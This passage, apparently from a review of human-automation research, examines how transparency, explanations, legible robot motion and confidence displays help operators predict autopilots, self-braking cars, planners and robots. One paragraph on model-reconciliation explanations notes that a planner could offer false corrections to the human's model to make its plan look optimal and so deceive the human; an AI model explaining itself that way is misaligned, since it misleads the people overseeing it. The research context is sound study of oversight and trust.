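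Suppose that when pilots dial in 7,500 feet under these conditions, the aircraft levels off 70% of the time and climbs away 30% of the time. The original display looks the same in both cases, so pilots do best by always expecting a level-off, which is correct 70% of the time. An indicator that distinguishes the two states raises the best possible accuracy to 100%.

A display can also give a pilot information without improving the best guess. Suppose an indicator shows only whether the climb was fast or slow, with each occurring half the time. After a fast climb the aircraft levels off in 90% of cases, and after a slow one in 50%. The best accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5, which is still 70%. The indicator is useful because a pilot who sees "slow" knows that the aircraft is as likely to climb through its assigned altitude as to level off, and can watch the altimeter. Accuracy also counts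 all errors equally. A pilot who always expects a level-off is right 70% of the time, but wrong every time the aircraft climbs through its assigned altitude.

This is an upper limit because it assumes an operator who knows the rule and the frequencies and always makes the best guess. Real pilots did not know that the rule existed.

The automatic trim of the Boeing 737 MAX has the same flaw, in that its response to a pull on the control column seems arbitrary. Barshi and colleagues trace this to a switch under the cockpit floor, which normally cuts off the electric trim motor when the pilot moves the column against the trim. MCAS, the system that forced the nose down in both fatal accidents, was meant to work while the pilot was pulling back, so the design disabled the switch whenever MCAS was active. The researchers suggest a conspicuous mode indication, an alert or education as remedies.

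By Degani and Heymann's reasoning, teaching crews about MCAS would have given them only part of what they needed to predict it. Retracting the flaps armed MCAS, so a crew that knew this could have ruled it out while the flaps were extended. With the flaps up, the crew still needed to know which system was moving the trim. The crew of the first aircraft had never heard of MCAS. The crew of the second had supposedly learned about it and reviewed how to disable it, but they crashed too. A single accident has too many causes to show whether education alone was insufficient.

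Computers can search for such flaws before an aircraft flies. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu's *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* reviews the use of mathematical proof to establish whether a model of a system has a desired property. The proof covers only the model, so the analyst must decide how much of the real machine to include. Rushby worked from descriptions of this kind of autopilot published by Degani and colleagues, and had to model more of the aircraft's dynamics than earlier examples had needed.

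Degani and Heymann used a flight simulator to build and check their model of the autopilot, but did not run an experiment on pilots. Their analysis proves that prediction must fail in some situations, but does not estimate how often pilots encounter them. A system that passes the test may still surprise an operator who has forgotten the rule or overlooked the display.

### Expected motion and revealing motion

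A person who works beside a robot can also learn about it by watching it move. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two properties that roboticists had often treated as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, so the observer reasons from "why" to "what". Motion is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it from the motion quickly and confidently, reasoning from "what" to "why".

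Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give a formula for each. They assume that people expect a robot to be efficient, which means that it keeps some cost C low. The cost might simply be the length of the path. The cheaper a path ξ to the goal, the more predictable it is:

predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

Legibility is the probability that the observer gives to the true goal G*, averaged over the whole motion, with a weight f(t) that counts the early moments more heavily:

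legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | ξ up to time t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

To calculate that probability, Dragan and Srinivasa assume that the observer compares the possible goals and asks how sensible the motion so far would be as a way of reaching each one:

P(G | ξ up to time t) ∝ P(G) × exp(−detour)

P(G) is the probability the observer gave to goal G at the start. The detour is the cost of the motion so far, plus the lowest cost of getting from the present position to G, minus the lowest cost of getting from the start to G. A motion that would be a long detour on the way to one bottle is evidence that the robot's goal is a different bottle.

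The two properties conflict when the possible goals are close together. For example, two bottles stand 2 units apart on a table, and a robot is to pick up the one on the right. Its hand starts 4 units back from them, midway between. The observer judges paths only by their length and at first thinks both bottles equally likely. The straight path is 4.12 units long, and when the hand has covered a quarter of the distance to the table, the observer gives the right-hand bottle a probability of only 54%. If the hand instead moves diagonally until it is directly in front of the right-hand bottle and then goes straight ahead, the probability at the same distance from the table is 65%. But this path is 4.41 units long, and its predictability score is a quarter lower, because an observer who already knew the goal would not expect the hand to swing out to the side.

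Dragan and Srinivasa tested the formulas on 432 people recruited online, using videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a human reaching for an object. Some participants learned the goal, drew the path they expected, and then rated how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. The paths designed to be legible produced faster correct guesses, averaging 6.75 on a score that combined speed with correctness, against 5.73 for the direct paths and 2.5 for random guessing. The direct paths matched expectations better by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but both effects were small.

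For HERB, however, the direct path was no more expected than the curved one. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people what they thought HERB would do, and got five different answers. One person thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object on a direct reach. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would push against the other object to help it grasp the bottle. The formula for predictability is accurate only if the assumption it uses about what people consider efficient for a particular machine is right, and people disagreed about HERB.

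The assumption about legibility also fails if the robot exaggerates too much. In a study of 320 people, more exaggeration made the dot's goal clearer up to a point but then stopped helping. In a follow-up with 90 people, the video stopped halfway. Participants were less confident about the goal with extreme exaggeration than with a moderate amount, and more likely to believe that the dot was heading for neither object. The formula can't account for this reaction because it assumes that the observer always chooses from a fixed list of goals. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how unpredictable the robot may become for the sake of legibility.

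*Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extended the work from videos to a task that people and a robot did together. The results suggested that predictable and legible motion improved performance as well as people's trust and comfort.

Pilots also infer the automation's goal from the aircraft's motion, which can be ambiguous. The crew that climbed through 27,000 feet saw a climb of 300 feet per minute, which probably looked much like the end of a normal level-off. If a display shows the goal, the operator doesn't have to infer it.

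### Explanations as corrections

A robot whose best plan looks strange can choose a more familiar plan, or keep the plan and explain it. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) propose a way to explain such a plan. Earlier planning programs had justified their plans in terms of their own models, which Chakraborti and colleagues call a "soliloquy". This may satisfy an expert debugging the program, but other people often have a different model of the task. In their approach, a plan needs explaining when it is best in the machine's model but not in the human's. The explanation is the smallest set of corrections to the human's model that makes the plan best there too. They call this model reconciliation, and it amounts to a precise definition of one kind of answer to the question "why?"

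In symbols, let π* be the robot's plan, M the human's model of the robot and its task, and E a set of corrections. M + E is the human's model after the corrections, and C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if the plan would not work. The explanation is the smallest E for which

C(π*, M + E) = min C(π, M + E)

where the minimum runs over all possible plans π. Every correction in E must agree with the robot's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this last requirement the program could find false corrections that made its plan look just as good, and so deceive the human.

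One example is Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm that has to carry a block from one place to another. It plans to pick up the block, tuck in its arm, move, and put the block down. The human sees no point in tucking the arm, because in the human's model the robot can move with its arm out. In reality, it might topple over. To explain the plan, it is enough to add to the human's model that the robot must tuck its arm before moving. In the corrected model, no shorter plan works.

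A minimal explanation can fail, though, when the human learns more about the robot. The robot must also crouch before it moves, and tucking its arm lowers its body automatically. If the human later learns that the robot must crouch, but not that tucking makes it crouch, they will expect separate tucking and crouching steps, and the robot's plan will look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a second kind of explanation, which must remain valid whatever else the human learns about the robot's model. In this example, it must tell the human both that moving requires crouching and that tucking the arm makes the robot crouch.

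Even minimal explanations that meet this stricter standard can be much shorter than a full list of differences. In one standard test problem with ten differences between the models, they contained only one or two corrections, but in another with five differences, they contained four or five. Computing time was a bigger obstacle. For one problem, the search for the smallest ordinary explanation took 18 seconds when the models differed in three places and nearly two hours when they differed in ten.

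The machine needs a model of what the human believes. Chakraborti and colleagues give it that model, though they acknowledge that a real system would have to learn it. They also assume that the human can find the best plan as well as the machine can. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) still presents the basic method for a perfectly rational human, and *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) still assumes a known user model. An explanation's size is also an imperfect guide to its usefulness. Several explanations may tie for smallest, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites work in which users valued some of these equivalent explanations more than others.

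Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on people in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, an empirical study with the same main title. In a mock rescue mission in a damaged building, the robot knew which corridors were blocked by rubble, but its human commander had an outdated map. In the first experiment, 22 students played the robot and explained its routes by marking changes on the commander's map. Without instructions to be brief, they mostly marked every difference. When the researchers asked for as little information as possible, most produced the minimal explanations that the theory defines. Many doubted that map changes were enough, and some added notes comparing the route with others the commander might have expected.

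In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander. They looked at a route, could give up a few points for an explanation, and then judged whether the route was the best one or merely workable. Those who asked for explanations overwhelmingly judged correctly. Participants asked less often about routes that already looked best on their own map, but still did so about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to caution and to the effort of checking routes, which fits poorly with a theory that assumes people plan perfectly.

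The study also gives an idea of how much worse a robot's routes can be if it avoids explanations. The robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed two or three corrections. Routes that matched the commander's old map needed no corrections but had an average cost of 16. The routes did not all come from the same maps, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but a robot that always does what people expect may have to take very long detours.

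These results show that people can use corrections to judge a plan they have been shown, but predicting the plan is harder. After the two-correction explanation of Fetch, a human would accept "tuck, then move" as an optimal plan. But if plans are ranked by their number of steps, "crouch, then move" looks equally good in the human's corrected model, because that model still omits the need to tuck the arm. The human therefore could not have predicted which of the two the robot would choose. To guarantee a correct prediction, the explanation would have to make the robot's plan the only optimal one.

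### Announcing one action or predicting many

A what-answer describes a single action. A person who reads "Fetch will now tuck in its arm" can predict only the next step. "Fetch has to tuck in its arm before it moves" also lets them predict that Fetch will do the same before every later trip. How-answers and why-answers can therefore let operators predict actions that the system never announced.

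The two remedies for the altitude problem differ in the same way. With an indicator reading "will level off at 7,500", the pilot knows what the aircraft will do at the altitude just dialed in. A pilot who knows the rule, and can see that the capture began at 7,000 feet, can predict what the aircraft would do at 6,000, 7,500 or 8,000 before touching the knob. At Bangalore, a well-trained crew who saw the name of the mode would have known several things about how the aircraft would descend. In the NASA diversion planner, the weights behind the choice of Cheyenne would help an operator guess that a mechanical fault might send the same aircraft somewhere else.

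The curved line on the Boeing 757's map showed pilots what the automation would do, and the computer updated it continuously. That may be all a pilot needs to monitor the next minute of flight. But a system can only announce what it will do in its current circumstances. Operators also have to decide whether to rely on the automation in situations that have not arisen yet, and to predict what will happen if they change a setting.

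However, predicting from a rule takes more effort than reading the result. Degani and Heymann note that a pilot who sees only the altitude at which the capture began still has to do a mental calculation, possibly close to the ground. An indicator that shows the result avoids this calculation and works for a pilot who has forgotten the rule. A rule can also be too simple, like the shortened explanation for Cheyenne. A wrong rule can mislead operators about many actions, rather than just one as a wrong announcement does.

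Not every how-answer or why-answer generalizes, either. "Somebody pushed the knob" correctly explains why the autopilot over Atlanta was holding its heading, but a pilot could not use it to predict much about the rest of the flight. Knowing only the system's goal may be just as unhelpful. The participants who watched HERB knew which object it was reaching for but still imagined different paths, because they had different ideas about how such a robot would move. They needed a how-answer as well. An explanation helps an operator make new predictions when it includes something that will hold again, such as the condition for a mode change or the weight a planner gives to each factor.

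The experiments on these formal accounts provide little direct evidence on generalization. Dragan and Srinivasa came closest by having participants draw a path knowing only the goal, but the researchers did not vary what people knew about the robot. Chakraborti and colleagues had people judge routes that the robot had already presented. A direct test would explain the robot's route on one map and then ask people to predict its route on another.

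People can also learn how a system behaves by watching it, without any explanation. Dragan and Srinivasa mention preliminary results in which familiarity with a robot's motion helped people when the motion was fairly natural, but was severely limited in its usefulness when the motion was less natural. Experience is likely to be least useful for rare events. Pilots could fly many routine climbs with the altitude-capture autopilot without learning its rule, because the rule mattered only when somebody selected an altitude the aircraft had already passed after the capture had begun.

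## What does each of the three answers do for the operator?

Announcing the system's next action is the simplest answer to test, because an experimenter can add or remove the message without changing anything else. Earlier work had shown that automation weakens operators' sense of agency, and the researchers who tried this hoped the messages would restore it.

### Announcing the next action

NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019) uses a light switch to illustrate the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling an action and its effects. People usually feel this when they turn on a light, but feel it less if the light comes on by itself or somebody forces their hand onto the switch. Researchers can ask people how much control they felt, but the answers may reflect what people think the experimenter wants to hear. Psychologists therefore also use an indirect measure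 called intentional binding. People tend to judge the delay between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than an equal delay after an involuntary movement, so researchers treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both measures to study an autopilot. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory, with no particular expertise in flying, watched a simulated aircraft follow its route. When another aircraft blocked the way, the computer pointed it out. Avoiding it took three steps: choosing a new heading, dialing it in, and pressing a button to engage it. Participants did all three in the least automated version. In the next version, the computer chose the heading, and in the one after that, it also dialed the heading in. In the most automated version, participants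 only watched. Between 0.75 and 2.25 seconds after the new heading was engaged, a message reported whether the aircraft had avoided the conflict. Participants estimated this delay each time, and after every nine trials they rated, from 0 to 3, how strongly they felt they had caused the maneuver.

With each step the computer took over, the ratings fell and the estimated delays grew longer, although automation had no significant effect on the estimates at the shortest delay. Participants always judged the time after the heading was engaged, but automating the earlier steps still affected their estimates. People who pressed the same button felt less responsible for the maneuver if the computer had chosen the heading. This feeling was accurate because they were doing less. Berberian and colleagues did not test whether people could predict what the autopilot would do, and they left the question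 of whether a stronger feeling of control goes with better performance to later research.

Le Goff, Rey and colleagues (2018), in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, tried to restore operators' feeling of control by answering the "what" question. In two experiments, people supervised an aircraft's automatic avoidance system while messages told them what it was about to do. The messages improved performance and made people more willing to accept what the system did. Pagliari and colleagues, whose review shares an author with the 2018 paper, report that the supervisors also felt more in control.

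A message about the next action can therefore help even if it gives no reason. But these results provide little evidence about whether supervisors could anticipate the system's actions, because each message stated the next one. To find out whether supervisors learned anything about the system from the messages, the researchers would have had to turn the messages off and ask supervisors what the system would do next.

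### "How" and "why" in a self-braking car

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) compared spoken messages in a driving simulator. The simulated car could brake by itself, and just before it did, a voice gave "how" information, such as "The car is braking," "why" information, such as "Obstacle ahead," or both. People drove poorly with only the "how" message. They preferred the "why" message and drove better with it. The two together led to the safest driving but also gave drivers more negative feelings.

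"The car is braking" was labelled a "how" message, but it is a what-answer because it names the action and leaves out the method. A how-answer might be "Braking hard to a stop in this lane." A driver who heard that would know not to expect a swerve and might check for a car close behind. Koo and colleagues therefore compared "what" with "why", and their poor result for "how" messages doesn't count against telling operators the method. The best evidence for how-answers still comes from accidents such as Bangalore and from formal analysis, rather than from an experiment that separates the method from the action.

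A what-answer helped the aircraft supervisors but not the drivers. One likely reason is that the drivers had to control a car themselves, within seconds, and "The car is braking" didn't help them decide what to do. "Obstacle ahead" did, but it would have been useful even in a car with no automation, so some of its benefit may have come from the warning about the road rather than from the explanation of the car's behavior. Testing a reason that contains no warning, such as "Keeping to the speed limit," would help to separate the two effects.

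Drivers preferred the "why" message but drove most safely with the combined message, so designers should not rely on preferences alone. The experiment measured attitudes and driving performance, but not whether drivers could predict when the car would next brake.

Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) came closer to measuring anticipation in *Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems*. A context-aware system acts on information that its users have not deliberately entered, following rules that they rarely see. More than 200 participants looked at examples of such a system at work, with automatically generated explanations, and then took a test of how well they understood it. The explanations were of four kinds:

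- A "why" explanation gives the reason for what the system did.
- A "why not" explanation gives the reason it did not do something else.
- A "how to" explanation gives the conditions under which the system would do a particular thing.
- A "what if" explanation gives what the system would do under particular conditions.

"How to" uses "how" in yet another sense, referring to the conditions for an action rather than the means of carrying it out. "How to" and "what if" relate most directly to anticipation because both can describe cases that have not happened.

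"Why" explanations increased people's understanding and trust. "Why not" explanations led to lower understanding but adequate performance. "Lower" probably means lower than with "why" explanations, since both kinds make systems more intelligible according to the paper's title. People may find "why not" explanations harder because they have to keep track of both the case that happened and the one that didn't.

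The benefit of "why" explanations fits the argument that reasons help people predict a system when they include something that will apply again. If a system follows fixed rules, each reason reveals part of a rule, and a person who has seen enough reasons can work out much of the rest. People would probably learn less from the reasons if the rules kept changing.

### Adding one answer to another

In 2016, Mercado and colleagues tested a planning program for operators of several uncrewed vehicles, adding the levels of the SAT model one by one. The information included uncertainty about the surroundings, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), which reports a later experiment with a similar task, Mercado's operators used the program's advice more accurately when they had more information, without taking longer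 or reporting a higher workload. They also gave higher ratings for trust and usability. Because each level was added to the ones before it, the 2016 experiment could not show how the program's reasons would affect an operator who did not know its plan.

In the later experiment, 131 students each completed 200 missions, choosing one of two uncrewed vehicles for each mission. A program called the Recommender proposed one as Plan A, and was right 75% of the time. The students could check its proposal against each vehicle's travel time, its fuel consumption and how easily others could detect it, along with the weight of each factor for that mission. Symbols on a map marked conditions, such as rain, that would change these figures.

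Each student worked with two versions of the display. The sparse one showed how much weight the Recommender gave to each factor. The full one also showed which vehicle it rated better on each factor and how it adjusted the figures for the conditions on the map. For example, if the Recommender had not accounted for some rain, the rain symbol was missing from its graph. The what-answer, "Plan A", was the same in both versions, so the full display mainly added reasons and projected outcomes.

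With the full display, the students accepted correct advice more often, made correct decisions faster and reported a lower workload. But they did not reject incorrect advice any more often, even though the display contained the evidence of the Recommender's mistakes.

The researchers summarized these results with two measures from signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for telling a signal from noise. Let H be the share of correct advice that people accept, and F the share of incorrect advice that they accept. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Then:

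d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first measure, d′, is higher when people are better at telling good advice from bad. The second, c, is lower when they are more inclined to agree with the system. Suppose, for illustration, that H rises from 80% to 88% while F stays at 40%. Then d′ rises from 1.09 to 1.43, which looks like better judgment, and c falls from −0.29 to −0.46, which means a stronger tendency to agree. The operator still accepts 40% of the bad advice. The students' results had the same pattern, so a higher d′ does not mean that operators will catch more of the system's mistakes. Deciding whether to accept a proposal involves a limited kind of prediction, about whether the system is wrong this time, but nobody asked the students to predict what the Recommender would propose.

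*Designing Human-Machine Interface for Autonomous Vehicles* (Debernard, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) worked out what information a highly automated car should show its driver for a lane change. *Principles of transparency for autonomous vehicles* (Pokam and colleagues, 2019) built partly on that work and tested different combinations of information. Forty-five participants evaluated five augmented-reality displays, which overlaid graphics on the view of the road. The displays differed in how much they showed about what the car had sensed, how it analyzed that information, what it decided, and how it carried out the action.

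Pokam and colleagues measured situation awareness, discomfort and preference, and their first results were mixed. Participants preferred the fullest display, and a display with no transparency did not help them understand their surroundings. The information that seemed most necessary was what the car had sensed, which is the evidence from a why-answer, and what it was doing, which is close to a what-answer. Together they resemble "Obstacle ahead" and "The car is braking", the combination that made driving safest in the simulator. Both experiments suggest that drivers benefit from seeing the evidence and the action, but it is less clear that they need the reasoning that connects them.

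People liked the fullest display in this experiment, but the combined message annoyed drivers in the other. The difference is probably that a driver can ignore part of a picture more easily than part of a spoken message. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites the experiment by Pokam and colleagues among those that generally support better performance with transparency, but that is a generous reading of provisional results on awareness, discomfort and preference. Situation awareness includes projecting what comes next, so the experiment did touch on anticipation, though its clearest finding was about the surroundings rather than the car's behavior.

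Verhagen's doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026), distinguishes disclosing information from clarifying it, and uses "transparency" only for disclosure. In simulated team tasks, Verhagen found that the effects of both depended on how much the person and the machine relied on each other. Results from drivers who mostly watch may therefore not apply to people who share a task with a robot.

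In one of Verhagen's experiments, an automated agent allocated morally sensitive decisions either to itself or to a human. The results suggest that people prefer being more involved to giving the agent more autonomy, and that they take on more moral responsibility when the agent explains a decision's potential consequences, which are level 3 information in the SAT model. The experiment measured trust, agreement and human control, not prediction, but it suggests that information can also change what people feel responsible for.

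Verhagen also built a system for firefighting robots. Firefighters usually steer such robots by camera, which is difficult in smoke. The system proposes the robot's next destination, explains the choice and drives the robot there autonomously, so it gives a what-answer and a why-answer for each stage of the route. Verhagen evaluated it with people who used it in person, and showed videos of it to firefighting experts and non-experts. Verhagen concludes that the system needs user training, further refinement and better software.

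### How confident is the system?

A system can also state how confident it is in its own advice. Two groups of researchers tested this and appeared to get opposite results. In *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions*, Vantrepotte and colleagues (2022) gave people an obstacle-avoidance task in which either the participant or the system chose the direction. When the system displayed its confidence, participants had a stronger sense of agency, felt surer of the decisions, performed better and rated the system more favorably.

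In the experiment with the Recommender, by contrast, confidence information had no overall benefit. Of the 131 students, 67 saw each proposal labelled "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and the other 64 saw no such labels. The students had learned in training that the labels meant 90% and 60%. The two groups did not differ in accuracy, speed, workload, trust or usability ratings.

Students who had the labels used them. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, they took longer to decide, reported a higher workload and agreed with it less often. As a result, they rejected more of both the bad and the good advice, and they were no better at telling one from the other.

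The disagreement is partly due to what the researchers compared. Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, used a task similar to the earlier one and described it in detail. Participants saw a cloud of moving dots for 0.8 seconds and had to avoid it by pressing the left or right arrow key. When it was on, the confidence display showed a score for each direction. A participant who saw 85 for "right" and 15 for "left" (illustrative figures) had in effect received a recommendation. With the display off, participants who were free to choose got no help from the system.

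In the free-choice trials, participants were correct 82.2% of the time with the display and 78.8% without it. The 34 participants whose data the researchers analyzed worked with three versions of the system. The improvement was significant only for the most reliable version, which was better at the task than they were. Good advice would produce the same pattern with or without a measure of confidence. The students in the Recommender experiment all received advice, so the labels could only help them decide how far to trust it. The 2022 experiment used a similar protocol, so the same explanation probably applies to its performance improvement.

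The labels in the Recommender experiment also gave the students little to gain. Each label appeared on half the missions. A student who relied only on the labels should have accepted every proposal, because even a somewhat confident one was more likely to be right than wrong. The expected accuracy was therefore

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 75%

which is what a student would get by accepting every proposal without looking at the labels.

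Labels can still help an operator who checks the advice, by indicating how much evidence to demand before rejecting it. But the possible gain is small. Suppose an operator's own checks have a d′ of 1.5, and the operator combines them with the labels optimally. By the standard formulas of signal detection theory, the operator would be right about 82.5% of the time without the labels and 84.7% with them. An operator who used the labels less than perfectly could easily lose that gain.

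McGuirl and Sarter did find a benefit in a 2006 study of pilots dealing with ice on an aircraft. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, pilots who saw the system's current confidence were less prone to follow wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. The system was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high, but only 25% of the time when it was low. Pilots could therefore do well by rejecting all low-confidence advice, and many reported doing so, although this meant rejecting some correct advice. If high and low confidence were equally common, the ideal operator from the previous example would gain almost nine percentage points from this information.

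The amount of other work may also matter. Confidence information also helped in experiments with graded alarms, which indicate how likely a problem is instead of only sounding or staying silent. Participants in those experiments had a second task at the same time, so they had less opportunity to check the alarms and more reason to depend on the grades. The students had only one task, with up to 25 seconds for each mission. The researchers had expected the students to check the Recommender's graphs when confidence was low, which would have made the full display more useful, but this did not happen.

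In these experiments, the researchers made the confidence information match how often the system was right. An overconfident system would give operators a reason to accept its mistakes.

### Feeling in control without being in control

The supervisors who read announcements of the next action reportedly felt more in control, but people can feel this way without gaining control. Pagliari and colleagues describe a game in which participants moved an on-screen dot that responded with a delay. When the computer ignored their incorrect commands, they had less influence over the dot but a stronger sense of agency. In a similar experiment, that sense remained stronger even when participants knew that the computer had improved their results. People seem to take good results as a sign of control.

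Vantrepotte and colleagues cite work by Ueda and colleagues in which people's sense of agency rose with low and medium levels of automation. It fell above 90% automation, although performance continued to improve, because participants could no longer credit themselves with the success.

Some of the increase in felt control that Pagliari and colleagues report for messages announcing an action could be an illusion. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) describes an older experiment in which people heard instructions for a movement just before another person made it. They felt some agency over the movement, although they had not moved. A supervisor who reads "turning left" just before an aircraft turns left is in much the same position.

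The supervisors' performance also improved, so the messages evidently did more than create a pleasant feeling. But the improvement does not rule out an illusion. The supervisors may have performed better because they knew what was coming, or because feeling more involved made them pay more attention.

The indirect measure of agency is inconclusive. In 2023, Vantrepotte and colleagues calculated binding as the perceived delay minus the actual delay, so a more negative number is supposed to mean a stronger sense of agency. With the confidence display on, the average was −184 milliseconds for the least reliable system and −121 for the most reliable one. With the display off, it was −156 when participants had to follow the system's choice and −121 when they chose for themselves. Taken at face value, these results mean that people felt more in control when the system was less reliable and when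 they had no choice.

Vantrepotte and colleagues had predicted the first of these results. They argue that people put more mental effort into a task when the system is unreliable, and that binding reflects this effort. If so, binding is a poor measure of whether people feel in control. The experiment also gives limited support to the idea that explanations increase agency. The abstract reports a stronger sense of agency with the more "explicable" system, but the confidence display had no significant effect on binding averaged over all trials. The display only changed how binding varied with reliability and with freedom of choice.

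There are other reasons for caution about binding. A NeuroBanter post argues that it can occur without any intentional action. Wen and colleagues add that the measure is very noisy and does not always match what people report. They also criticize ratings, because participants who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to rate each one differently, even if they feel equally in control in all of them.

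The same results are a problem for Pagliari and colleagues' theory that explanations make people accept a system by increasing their sense of agency. In the 2023 study, participants' average rating of the system's usefulness rose from 45 for the least reliable version to 67 for the most reliable, while binding became weaker. People accepted the system that worked best, even though the weaker binding suggested that they felt less agency with it.

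Pagliari and colleagues suggest that an illusion of control might still be useful for keeping operators engaged, though they acknowledge that creating one deliberately raises ethical questions. Wen and colleagues worry that drivers who lose the sense of agency will stop paying attention and rely too much on the automation, and they mention reports of Tesla drivers falling asleep with Autopilot on. But in another experiment they describe, drivers who looked engaged, because reminders got them to hold the wheel and watch the road, still failed to stop the car from hitting an object. An operator who wrongly feels in control may also see less need to check what the system is doing.

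Researchers could separate the feeling of control from actual control by announcing the next action in two versions of a system, one that supervisors can override and one that they cannot. If the announcements increased the feeling equally in both, it would not depend on actual control. The experiment should also include some wrong announcements or unsafe actions, to test whether supervisors who can step in do so in time.

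## Do operators work better with transparent automation?

Most experiments on automation transparency compare a display that discloses more about the automation with one that discloses less, and measure how well people do a task with each. Several researchers have reviewed the results across experiments. They agree that transparency sometimes improves performance but disagree about whether it does so on average.

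### What the reviews found

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched three databases for experiments published between 2000 and early 2021 in fields where mistakes can endanger people. They kept 17 of 1,575 papers, all of which compared different degrees of transparency and measured operators' situation awareness, mental workload or performance. The oldest was from 2014. Nine of the 17 involved military tasks, mainly with drones or ground troops, and eight of the 17 used the SAT model.

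The results depended on the operator's job. In six experiments, people responded to proposals from the system. Transparency generally helped them judge the proposals without adding to their workload, although its effect on their speed varied. In five others, people supervised the automation and stepped in when necessary. Most of these experiments showed some combination of better awareness, lower workload and better performance. In the other six, people only watched. The effects were unclear, partly because researchers had little performance to measure.

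Only two of the 17 papers reported a higher workload, and none reported that people's decisions became less accurate. But 12 of the papers used students or other non-experts, the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and some papers gave too few statistics for a numerical comparison. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore recorded only whether each outcome rose, fell or stayed the same, which cannot show how large the benefit is.

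*Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) statistically combined the effects from separate experiments. It found that transparency had a large effect on accuracy and a medium effect on speed, according to the summary in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025). By a common convention, a large effect is about 0.8 standard deviations and a medium one about 0.5. If accuracy follows a normal curve, a large effect means the average operator with the transparent system is more accurate than about 79% of operators without it. The meta-analysis also found that transparency improved situation awareness and made people depend more on the automation, which helps only when the automation is right.

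A second meta-analysis was less favorable. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. This does not necessarily contradict the first result. Suppose ten studies find an average improvement of 0.4 standard deviations, but their results differ widely, with a standard deviation of 0.6 between studies. The 95% confidence interval for the true average is then

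0.4 ± 2.26 × 0.6 ÷ √10, or −0.03 to 0.83

These figures are illustrative, but they show how a small set of inconsistent studies can be compatible with both no effect and a large effect.

Rajabiyazdi gives more weight to the inconsistency. In a talk summary published by TorCHI, a Toronto human-computer interaction group, Rajabiyazdi finds little evidence that transparency is a "generalizable principle", because different ways of applying it have produced contradictory results even in similar settings. Rajabiyazdi also tested 24 people on a machine-learning system that gave equipment maintenance advice, and found no evidence that giving a reason for its advice improved how they relied on it. An experiment that small could easily miss a moderate benefit.

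The disagreement probably arises largely because researchers have counted very different things as transparency, including colored icons, spoken messages and full accounts of a calculation. Transparency often helps, but its average effect across such different designs is a poor guide to how well a new display will work. All 17 experiments in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues also compared less information with more, so they cannot show which additions were useful.

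### Does each SAT level help?

The SAT model predicts more specifically that operators will do better when a display shows the system's reasoning as well as its plans, and better still when it adds projections and uncertainty. In 2020, Skraaning and colleagues compared this prediction with the published results. Task performance improved in the predicted order in some cases but not in others. Effects on workload were mostly weak or absent. Trust increased clearly in one experiment, but in another only during some blocks of trials. Of the five experiments they listed under situation awareness, three had no results for it, one found small improvements, and one found no improvement.

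The experiments also contradict each other about uncertainty. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five early studies for Australia's defense research organization. In one, people trusted the system more only when it disclosed its uncertainty. In another, they trusted it more when it gave its reasoning, but disclosing uncertainty did not increase their trust. Giving reasoning and uncertainty together made a system seem easier to use in one study, but adding uncertainty information made a system seem harder to use in another.

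Bhaskara found that information about a system's reasoning generally improved performance, but in some experiments, adding more information made performance worse. The evidence that giving reasons helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that each further level of information does.

Skraaning and colleagues conclude that it is too early to accept SAT as a validated framework. They would like experiments with a baseline condition, because an experiment in which every participant sees at least level 1 cannot measure the benefit of the whole scheme. They are not rejecting transparency, and two of them had already published some of the best evidence for it.

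### Three experiments in a nuclear control room

In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) tested licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the operation of an entire nuclear plant. The operators already knew the plant and its procedures, unlike the students in most transparency experiments.

In the first two experiments, the automation worked on individual components. It included interlocks (which block an action until certain conditions hold), controllers, protection systems and short automatic programs. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the transparent displays showed automatic activity next to the component it affected. Crews also had separate, more detailed displays and received spoken and visual messages about what the automation was doing.

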